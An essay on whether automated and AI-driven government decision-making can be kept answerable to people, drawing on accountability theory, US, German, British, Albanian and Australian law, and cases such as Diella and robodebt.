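# Can Automated Government Be Kept Answerable to People?

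## The principle and the systems it now has to cover

Public accountability is the principle, in constitutional and administrative law, that whoever exercises public power must answer for how they use it. It covers both a minister who closes a hospital and a clerk who turns down a claim for housing benefit. Its constitutional sources vary between countries, but the lawyers who developed it mostly had human officials in mind. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Lord Sales (2025) explains that English law developed by requiring individual officials to explain their decisions to the courts. Governments now give a growing share of officials' work to software, which can calculate an entitlement, score a claimant as a fraud risk, draft a refusal letter or complete a whole transaction. It is still unclear whether lawyers and administrators can turn the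 principle into duties that someone can check and enforce when software does the work.

Officials answer both to the public as a whole and to the individuals their decisions affect. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature questions ministers, and ministers answer for the departments below them. An individual affected by a decision can ask for reasons, put their own side at a hearing and, if that fails, go to court. Sales, drawing on *Osborne v Parole Board*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court case, justifies the hearing on the ground that people regard themselves as responsible agents and so should have the chance to take part in decisions about them. A court reviewing the decision asks whether the official followed a fair procedure, stayed within their legal powers and reached a result that a reasonable official could have reached. It does not normally ask whether the decision was the best one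 available.

A legislature looks mainly at overall figures, such as cost, delay and error rates, while a claimant looks at one file. An agency can therefore satisfy one and fail the other. It can publish a respectable annual error rate while a widow never learns why her pension stopped. A claimant can also win an appeal without anyone noticing the same mistake in a thousand other files. Such repeated mistakes are more likely when one program has processed all the files.

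### What it means to answer

Answerability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which uses the word accountability and notes how close it is to answerability. Bovens wanted a narrow meaning because the broad one had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His companion paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement through which others can hold them to account. The mechanism is the more useful idea here because anyone can check a tribunal's power to reverse a refusal, unlike a civil servant's sense of responsibility.

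Bovens asks four questions about any such arrangement: who gives the account, to whom, about what, and why they feel obliged to give it. His definition also covers the process and the consequences. Leaving out the question of why they feel obliged gives five working questions: who answers, to whom, for what, by what process and with what consequences.

In a large organisation it is hard to say who is accountable, because many officials handle a policy before it affects anyone. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. Those held accountable usually answer to several forums at once. He lists political forums such as parliaments, courts, administrative forums such as auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen, professional peers, and interest groups and clients. Each applies its own standards, so an agency can satisfy the auditor and lose in court. The conduct at issue may be the spending,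 the legality of a decision, the fairness of a procedure or the results. The actor first supplies information and justification, then the forum asks questions and passes judgement.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still win redress for people, and because the pressure may come from elsewhere, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pursues the minister. His position seems stronger for automated government, because a department with a language model can produce any number of explanations with almost no effort, and it has little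 reason to correct anything if those explanations can lead to nothing. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" more narrowly, for only the first step, giving reasons.

Answerability is easy to confuse with transparency, control and obedience. Transparency is the closest of the three. A department that posts its source code online is transparent, but no particular body has to read the code, ask about it or judge it, which is why Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. Control is broader than answerability because it includes orders, budgets and incentives that steer conduct beforehand without anyone having to justify anything. Obedience means doing what a superior instructs. An official or a program can follow every instruction perfectly and never explain any of them to the people they hurt.

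### From rules in code to agents

Much government automation is simpler than the debate about AI suggests. In the simplest kind, a programmer writes the eligibility rules into code as a series of steps, and the computer applies them to every claim. Sales gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, where "if A, then B" logic determines who qualifies without human input. Anyone who can read code can compare the rule with the statute.

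Other systems take their rules from data. Developers give a program the records of many past cases, often with their outcomes, and the program finds statistical patterns associated with each outcome. It can then score a new case, for example by estimating the probability of fraud. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that the US Department of Veterans Affairs was developing a program to predict whether a veteran is likely to attempt suicide. No official wrote down the rule behind a learned model's score, and if the model is large, officials may be unable to state the rule afterwards. Sales points out that this hampers both sides of a court case, because the claimant cannot see what to challenge and the department cannot explain what it has to defend.

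The newest systems rest on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and respond to instructions in ordinary language. An agent is a language model that has access to databases, forms or payment systems and can choose its own steps towards a goal. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) defines agents for the public in much the same way. In July 2026 the government of Ajman, one of the seven emirates, announced that it had used agentic AI to renew a trade licence, according to the state news agency WAM in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). The business gets a notice before its licence expires and then uses an AI assistant in an app. If the tenancy contract also needs renewing, the assistant deals with the municipal planning department before it completes the licence renewal. Anyone who later wants to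 know what happened has to trace actions across more than one office.

Automation can also help answerability. Sales observes that immigration and welfare involve too many decisions for any human official to check a new one against all the earlier ones. Software, he says, can apply a rule consistently, and its designers can make it leave a good audit trail. He also warns that code can be too rigid for the unusual claimant, and that an audit trail is useful only if officials can understand it.

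A legal text that refers only to "AI" may leave out the oldest of these systems. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the main rules for their use of AI in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its definition covers models of any size, however simple, but excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from human-written rules, such as a hand-coded calculator used to refuse thousands of claims. "Automated decision system" is a safer term for software that makes a decision about a person or a policy, or that produces the score, recommendation or draft on which an official acts.

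That definition deliberately covers both systems that make decisions and systems that support them, a distinction on which much of the law depends. In the first case, the software refuses the claim and the letter goes out. With decision support, an official formally takes the decision with a score or draft in front of them. Under OMB's own test, a use of AI is "high-impact" and subject to stricter duties if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's rights, safety or access to public services. An official's oversight does not by itself take a use out of the category.

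Agencies still have room to argue that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then classified as something less. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who studied the filings, told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on the "principal basis" wording, which she called extremely narrow. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). A month later, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported an inspector general's finding that the Small Business Administration needs to classify its high-impact uses better.

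Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, proposed to FedScoop that the test should instead be whether a system is part of the decision-making process at all. This is easier to establish, because software and human judgement usually mix and nobody can measure which was the principal factor. Her test would cover more systems, though perhaps fewer than agencies fear, because the requirement of a significant effect could still exclude trivial uses.

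### How much of government this already is

US agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, including 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. The total rose 105% from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop instead puts the growth at nearly 70%, which implies a starting figure of about 2,100.

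The total includes uses at every stage, including some that agencies have not yet deployed and about 9% that they have retired. Global Government Forum, in *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles in a year*, reports that 1,818, about half, are deployed or in pilot. Part of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research uses it had previously left out. The total omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies also need only certify that they have certain off-the-shelf commercial uses, without describing each one, unless the use is high-impact. The inventory counts uses rather than decisions, so one entry may affect a handful of employees and another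 every veteran who telephones a call centre.

The United Arab Emirates has set a much more sweeping target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). During those two years the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. In Bovens's terms this is a real relation of accountability, with an actor, a forum and consequences, but the officials answer upwards to the head of government.

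In May the cabinet approved the first list of services to move and a training programme for 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. By October the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, was describing limits. *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*, in Gulf News, reports that he told a conference that about 30% of services carry too much risk for the government to consider, that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and that an effect on someone's livelihood is "a red line". That line will be hard to draw, because even a clerical step like renewing a trade licence, which Ajman's assistant does, can affect a shopkeeper's livelihood if the renewal fails.

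The UAE cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November 2026. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026) reports the target as a move to models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. That wording could cover decision support as well as autonomous decisions. Mira, an assistant that will let people deal with the government in their own words, is due in March 2027. All these figures come from the government that set the target, and they describe its plans more than its results.

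American agencies are also adopting AI agents, with less fanfare. *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) cites a survey, sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, in which 53% of federal technology executives were exploring or piloting agents and 15% had already deployed them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses Salesforce agents to process requests in several offices, including its Office of Appeals. A Salesforce executive has said the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions.

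### Duties that someone can check

An executive's assurance binds nobody, and a general commitment to fairness binds an agency only loosely. Sales distinguishes the values behind public law, such as fairness and transparency, from its principles, which are definite enough for a court to apply. An agency that runs software needs operational duties, which are more specific still. An operational duty states who owes it, what an overseer can check, who does the checking and what happens after a breach.

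The OMB memorandum contains a usable example. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must write an impact assessment, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. The assessment must cover matters including the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, so there is something definite to inspect. A reviewer who did not help develop the system examines the assessment, and OMB can demand proof that the agency has complied. If a system does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it. All four parts are present, but each leaves some leeway. The reviewer works for the same agency, small pilot programmes are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

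The duty has already been tested, in a way, at the IRS. The inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact systems and found no documented impact assessment for two of them and no record of data-quality testing for four, as ExecutiveGov reported in *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). An outside reviewer was therefore able to check compliance, but the consequence was milder than the memorandum's text suggests. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, yet the IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November.

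Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-making uses a questionnaire to sort federal systems into four levels of impact, with stricter requirements at the higher levels, such as a final decision by a human. Yet in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), the administrative law scholar Paul Daly describes the directive as non-binding and without sanctions for departments that ignore it. He does not think legislation would easily fix this. Technology changes faster than statutes, so a statutory duty may be out of date by the time anyone enforces it.

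### The benefits-office case

In this invented example, an office uses an automated decision system to handle the 2,000 claims it receives each working day. It refuses 200 of them, including 10 from people who met the conditions and should have been paid. After a software update, these wrong refusals rise to 50 a day, while total refusals stay at 200.

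## The chain of authority from voters to officials

In the benefits-office case, a refusal binds the claimant only because the office holds public power lawfully. Voters elected a legislature or a president, who put a minister in charge of benefits, and the minister appointed a director, who hired the clerks. Instructions and the threat of dismissal pass down the same route. The chain of authority is this series of elections, appointments, instructions and removals, which connects each exercise of public power to the voters.

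When software refuses 200 claims a day, the chain of authority no longer has a clerk at the bottom. How much that matters depends on which link is most important under a country's constitution. American judges argue mainly about the power to remove officials. German judges also consider who appointed the official and which statutes and instructions the official had to follow, while the British system relies on a minister who answers to Parliament.

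### Removal and review in the United States

The US Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but the only means of removing them it mentions is impeachment. Congress had to face the question of dismissal in 1789, when it set up the first departments. Some members thought the Senate should consent to dismissals, and others thought Congress could settle the matter as it liked. James Madison argued that the power belonged to the president alone. He said that only this arrangement would preserve "the chain of dependence", in which officers of every grade "depend, as they ought, on the President, and the President on the community".

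Madison's phrase reappears in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told Slaughter that her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Six of the nine justices held that this limit on removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it for the same agency.

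Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the clause that gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can do all the work alone, so other officials use that power on the president's behalf. If the president could not dismiss them, Roberts reasoned, the president could not fairly answer for what they did, and voters would not know whom to blame. In his account, officials answer to the president because the president can remove them, and the president answers to the people. He cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people at the top tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", which is close to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

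Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed that responsiveness to the president is valuable but denied that it outranks everything else. She wrote that the Constitution also makes room for continuity and impartial administration, and that officials who fear dismissal may become servile. She added that presidents always had some control over the FTC. The president chooses its chair, influences its budget and could always remove a commissioner for neglect, and its priorities did change from one administration to the next. Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but wrote that electoral accountability is "a good thing" that "cannot be the only thing". He worried that the president now also controls the power Congress has given such agencies to make rules and judge disputes.

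The majority's chain does little to make officials answer for a single refused pension. A voter judges everything a president has done with one vote every four years, and a wrongly refused claimant is unlikely to change the result. Sotomayor's wider list of controls better describes what restrains agencies from day to day. Roberts is more convincing when he insists that somebody identifiable must take the blame, because an agency with many partial overseers may end up accountable to none of them.

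The ruling also leaves many officials outside the strict chain. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a superior officer and are often appointed by a department head. The ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants, but for now a clerk who handles benefit claims usually has a protected job.

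Lower down the chain, review by a superior can matter more than the power to dismiss. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned administrative patent judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. They could cancel a company's patent, and nobody above them in the executive branch could reverse the decision. Arthrex, a medical-device company that lost a patent this way, argued that only officers nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate could hold such final power. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four. It left the patent judges in place but allowed the director of the Patent and Trademark Office, who is such an officer, to review their final decisions and issue different ones. The director must have this power but does not have to use it in every case.

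*Arthrex* is about human officers, so it does not directly govern a computer program, but its reasoning is easy to apply to one. In the benefits-office case, it would require a senior official with the power to reopen any of the 200 daily refusals. A minister could grant that power with one signature, but the official would struggle to use it well because nothing distinguishes the ten wrong refusals from the other 190. After the software update, 50 refusals a day would be wrong, but the official would still see a total of 200 and have no obvious reason to look harder.

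### Appointment and content in Germany

Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, begins: "All state authority is derived from the people." The people exercise that authority in elections and through legislative, executive and judicial bodies. German judges and scholars have developed this article into a detailed doctrine of democratic legitimation, which requires the state to be able to trace its decisions back to the people.

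Brandl-Michel (2021), in *Maßstäbe demokratischer Legitimation*, distinguishes three channels in the traditional version of the doctrine. In the institutional channel, the constitution itself sets up an executive and gives it a role. The personal channel is an unbroken series of appointments. Parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor selects the ministers, and a minister or someone under the minister appoints the official. In the substantive channel, parliament fixes the content of officials' decisions by statute, and ministers fill in the rest by instruction and answer to parliament for how their officials carry these out.

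The Federal Constitutional Court looks at the combined strength of these channels, which it calls the level of legitimation. A tightly drafted statute can partly make up for a weak appointment, and the other way round. The more a decision matters, the higher the level must be. In 1995 the Court applied this test to a law on staff representation in the state of Schleswig-Holstein. The law let arbitration boards make binding decisions in some disputes inside public offices, and the Court objected that an authority answerable to parliament had to keep the final say on important decisions.

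The Court has been less strict about bodies outside the ordinary ministries. In 2002 it accepted an arrangement in which members help to run two water associations in North Rhine-Westphalia, because a statute defined the associations' tasks and powers closely enough and properly appointed officials supervised them. Some scholars go further and hold that legitimacy can also come from fair procedures, the participation of those affected or good results. Brandl-Michel finds that, after decades of debate, German lawyers still disagree on whether legitimacy has one source or several.

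This doctrine is more helpful with software than the American one because it covers the content of a decision as well as the person who takes it. With the hand-coded grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, the personal channel is weak because no official looks at the file. But if the code matches the statute, the substantive channel is very strong, perhaps stronger than with a human clerk, because what parliament decided reaches the claimant almost unchanged. Germany's federal law on administrative procedure follows a similar logic in allowing fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion or margin of judgement.

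### The minister who answers to Parliament

In Britain, and in countries that adopted its system of government, ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do. Lawyers call this ministerial responsibility. It is a convention, so members of parliament, rather than courts, enforce it. They can question a minister, demand a correction and, as a last resort, force the minister out of office.

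The best-known statement of the rule came after the Crichel Down affair of 1954. Officials had mishandled farmland in Dorset that the state had bought compulsorily before the war, and the agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned. The home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, then told the House of Commons how ministers must answer for their officials. Ministers must defend officials who followed an order or acted within policy. If an official makes a minor mistake, the minister must acknowledge it and put it right. If an official does something seriously wrong without the minister's knowledge or approval, the minister need not defend it but must still account to Parliament for it.

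In principle, the convention can cover software without much trouble. The public has no direct claim on the clerk, who works in the minister's name, and this would be the same if the clerk were a machine. A minister who has to tell the Commons why 50 people a day lost their benefits cannot reply that a computer did it, just as Dugdale could not leave the matter with his officials.

In practice ministers have found ways around the rule. After escapes from British prisons in the mid-1990s, the home secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed the head of the Prison Service, Derek Lewis, and stayed in office. Howard said that he was responsible for policy and Lewis for operations. A minister could similarly say that the decision to buy an automated system was policy, and that its wrong refusals were an operational matter for the agency or its supplier.

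Maxwell Fyfe's rule also assumes that the minister can find out what went wrong. The department can ask a clerk about a mistake, but when a learned model makes one, there may be nobody in the department who knows why. The minister can then tell Parliament only that errors occurred and that the supplier is investigating. By the definition at the start, such a minister has appeared before Parliament but has not explained anything.

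### The case against software as a link

All three traditions can support an argument that software should never take the clerk's place. It has two premises. First, only someone whom a superior has appointed, can instruct and can remove may exercise public power. Second, nobody appoints software to an office, and nobody can punish it. It follows that software may not exercise public power.

The first premise is too strong. Judges exercise public power, and no minister may tell them how to decide a case. The governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from dismissal even after *Slaughter*. The German water associations include people whom no minister chose. Every constitution allows some missing links in the chain of authority as long as something else makes up for them, such as a detailed statute, a public hearing or a court of appeal. A weaker premise is consistent with these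 examples, namely that whoever exercises public power must stay under the effective control of people who answer for it. That premise could permit software, but it requires proof that the control works.

The second premise is true in the ordinary sense of the words, although officials can do things to software that look similar. Adopting a system resembles an appointment, especially where a named official signs to accept the risk, as under the OMB memorandum. Switching it off resembles a dismissal. The resemblance is weakest for sanctions. In *Humphrey's Executor* the Court observed that someone who holds a job at another person's pleasure will not stay independent of that person, and Madison relied on the same fact when he spoke of dependence. The threat of dismissal influences people in advance because they want to keep their posts. Withdrawing a program stops further harm, but the threat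 of withdrawal cannot make the program careful beforehand. Sanctions can encourage care only in the people who chose the program, tested it and left it running.

Defenders of automation use this point to argue that software is an instrument, like a rubber stamp or a pocket calculator, and that the official who adopts it exercises the power. In their view, the argument proves only that a machine cannot hold an office, which hardly anyone disputes. The rules on delegation determine whether an official who relies heavily on such an instrument has legally handed over the decision. If the defenders are right, the chain of authority runs from the voters to the official and ends there, and the program is part of the official's equipment.

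The reply is convincing for a calculator, because the official who uses one has already settled the rule and the machine only applies it faster. It is harder to accept for a model that learns from past cases. Suppose the benefits office trains a model on ten years of decisions, and the model starts giving lower scores to people who have moved house often. Parliament did not enact that criterion, no minister ordered it, and the director who signed the contract may not know about it. In German terms, the substantive channel has weakened where the personal channel was already weak.

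A human clerk may have odd private criteria too, and no statute controls everything a clerk thinks. But a superior appoints the clerk, can question them about a file and can discipline them, so the personal channel is strong even though the substantive one is loose. Hand-written code has a strong substantive channel but a weak personal one. A learned model that decides by itself may be weak on both, and this seems to me the most serious form of the constitutional objection.

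German scholars have developed a literature on this problem, including Herold's (2020) monograph on the democratic legitimation of automated administrative acts, *Demokratische Legitimation automatisiert erlassener Verwaltungsakte*. One remedy that follows from the doctrine is to strengthen the substantive channel. Parliament can pass a statute that names the decisions a model may influence and the factors it may use. A minister can set the error rate at which the office must stop using the model. The director can test each new version against cases with known answers before the office uses it on real claims. Although nobody would have written the model's inner rule, appointed people would have decided what the model may do and checked that it stays within those limits.

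Testing matters even when an update changes neither the law nor the minister's policy, as in the benefits-office case. A director who had tested and approved the new version could explain that choice. But if the supplier had installed it overnight, the treatment of 40 more people a day would have changed without a decision by anyone in the chain.

Some who favour automation go further and claim that software could strengthen the chain. A minister's guidance normally passes through several layers of managers, and each office interprets it a little differently. An agency can give a language model the same guidance in ordinary language and apply it to every file on the same day. This would improve the substantive channel if tests showed that the model followed the guidance. It would also give whoever holds office more control over the administration, which does not always make government more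 answerable to the public.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closer than any other country to giving software a named place in the chain. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as the member of government in charge of public procurement. Diella was already the virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. According to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), decisions on tenders would move gradually from the ministries to Diella, and procurement would become entirely free of corruption. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reported in May 2026 that the Council of Ministers' website describes Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

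The legal text is far more modest. The president's decree of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister. Article 2, in AI World's English version, also gives him "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Three days later the president approved a 16-member cabinet, which DW noted did not include Diella. The decree therefore makes Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, but it leaves open who answers to a company that loses a particular tender because of the system.

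Rama also changed his own account, later saying that Diella only processes data and makes no decisions. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes him as saying "we decide for her". This describes Diella as an instrument, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to take tender decisions away from the ministries. The avatar's speech to parliament on 18 September made a different argument, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

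El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, Albania's AI minister, made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. It also reports that anti-corruption prosecutors later had the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency behind Diella, placed under house arrest. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* explains that the two are accused of steering contracts to favoured companies and that the agency reports directly to the prime minister. The accusations concern the officials' conduct, not the software's output, but they undercut the idea that an AI minister removes the danger of nepotism because it has no cousins. People with interests of their own still build and run the system.

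Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike the Diella clauses from the decrees. They argued that only real people may hold government office and that an algorithm cannot be accountable to citizens. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It stated that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, in an announcement that Epoka e Re printed in full in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

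The judges gave their full reasons on 9 November. They described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, as *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports. The body or official with the legal power to act remains responsible for anything done through AI. They cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

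A constitutional court has adopted the instrument reply, though it declined to decide the case on the merits. The majority found that the clauses were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule that it could review. It found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over powers between institutions. It also found that the rules on who may be a minister did not apply, because Diella is a program and not a person. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes this last passage at length.

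Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They wrote that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, so the state may not present a program as one, and that the title is more than a matter of image. They have the better argument on the title, because a losing bidder who believes that a minister called Diella judged the tender may not realise that an official's decision can be challenged. The majority's principle is more useful once the bidder has found that official, who cannot then avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

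Albania lacked duties to put the principle into effect. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society organisations, found that the country's existing instruments on AI offered technical guidance but no clear legal obligations and no mechanism for oversight or responsibility. A draft law on AI has since gone out for public consultation, from 29 May to 26 June 2026. Agjencia Kombëtare e Shoqërisë së Informacionit (AKSHI) ran the consultation, according to its *Modeli për dokumentin konsultativ* (2026).

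## When using software amounts to giving the decision away

According to Albania's Constitutional Court, a technological tool cannot transfer a public power away from the person who holds it. Yet an official can formally keep a power while leaving its use entirely to someone else. Judges developed a rule against this long before computers. When a legislature gives an official discretion, meaning a choice that the law leaves open, the official must exercise it and may not hand it on without the legislature's permission. The legislature chose that office for a reason, perhaps its expertise or its place in the chain of authority, and an official who hands the decision to someone else undoes that selection.

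Delegating a legal power means having someone else exercise it, which is different from getting help to exercise it oneself. Help is lawful, and no large office could work without it. A minister can take advice, commission a report and sign a letter that somebody else drafted. But the signature looks the same whether or not the minister thought about the matter. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, an English case of 1970, a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister had a policy of refusing permission unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The refusal went out in the housing minister's name, but the judge quashed it because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

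A benefits clerk who refuses every claim that a program scores below a certain mark is in much the same position as that housing minister. What matters is whether the clerk looked at anything else and would ever have departed from the score. If the statute fixes everything, for example by paying a set sum to everyone over 66 with an income below a stated figure, the clerk has no discretion to give away, and a program can do the arithmetic. But many benefit rules require someone to judge whether two people live together as a couple, or whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

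### Acting in the minister's name

The Carltona principle, named after a 1943 Court of Appeal case, lets British ministers avoid the rule against delegation for most of their work. Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and a civil servant signed the notice that took over a food factory. The company objected that the minister in charge had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, and that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. On this view, the minister has not delegated the decision at all.

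Lord Greene's reasoning can easily be extended to software. He relied on the volume of work, which is an even better argument for a program that handles 2,000 claims a day than for a clerk who handles 20. He also relied on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament, including for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it competently. A minister could answer in the same way for choosing a poor program.

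But Lord Greene had in mind responsible officials inside a department, who can notice that a file looks odd and refer it to a superior. The people who wrote a program may never have worked for the minister. Lord Greene also left it to Parliament, rather than the courts, to judge the minister's choice of official. If judges treated software the same way, a claimant could not easily complain in court that the minister had picked a bad program.

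Even a person cannot always decide on a minister's behalf under the Carltona principle. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from prison in the 1970s, because a junior minister had considered his detention order and the law required the Secretary of State to do so personally. For benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. The drafters apparently did not want to depend on judges treating a computer as a civil servant under Carltona.

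### A letter without a decision

Without such a statute, a court may conclude that nobody has made a decision at all. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to waive. An officer with authority to do so spoke to him and his accountant, then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The officer had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and eventually waived only a very small part of the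 remaining interest.

Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter but ruled against him. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority. The judges accepted that people might think the result unfair but expected such situations to be rare.

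Justice Kerr dissented and doubted that they would stay rare. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when technology has changed how agencies decide. He would have asked whether the officer was doing the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one an official dictates, gets back with an error, and signs without checking. The agency could not disown that letter by saying the official had meant something else, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's letter differently.

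The majority did not discuss full automation, but their test fits it badly. If a program refuses a claim that no person has considered, there is an outward expression with no mental process behind it. In *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), the legal scholar Anna Huggins warns that fully automated discretionary decisions may then fall outside Australia's main statute on judicial review. That would give agencies a perverse incentive to remove people from the process altogether.

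That danger is real, though probably smaller than it looks. The majority were interpreting one power in tax law and accepted that their general statement might not apply to every issue. If a refusal turns out not to be a decision, the claim is still undecided, and Australian law lets people go to court over a failure to decide. The greater unfairness is to people like Pintarich, who rely on a favourable letter that the agency later disowns. Kerr's test protects them better because it depends on what they can see, such as the letter, and they have no way of checking what an officer was thinking.

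### Making the computer's output the official's own

Legislators can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as the official's, which lawyers call deeming. Huggins lists 24 Australian federal statutes that authorise computers to make decisions for the responsible officer, on subjects from citizenship to aged care. A typical clause lets a department head arrange for the use of computer programs under the head's control, and treats the programs' decisions as the head's own. Under such a clause, it matters much less, or not at all, that nobody went through a mental process.

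Deeming a computer's decision to be an official's lets the claimant know whose decision to challenge, but it doesn't provide anyone who can explain the decision. A department head may be deemed to have made thousands of decisions in a day without knowing anything about any of them. The Carltona principle uses a similar fiction when it treats an official's decision as the minister's, but the minister can ask the official who made it.

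Australia's robodebt scheme shows how little a deeming clause guarantees. From 2016 the welfare agency looked for overpaid benefits by comparing its records with tax data. If people did not provide proof of their earnings, the program averaged their annual income across the year, although the law required the agency to use their actual fortnightly earnings. Staff checking discrepancies by hand had dealt with about 20,000 a year, while the automated system sent out 20,000 notices a week. The statute named a responsible official throughout. As Huggins notes, social security law also expressly authorised automated decisions, but that authorisation did not make the averaging lawful. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth at least A$1.8 billion.

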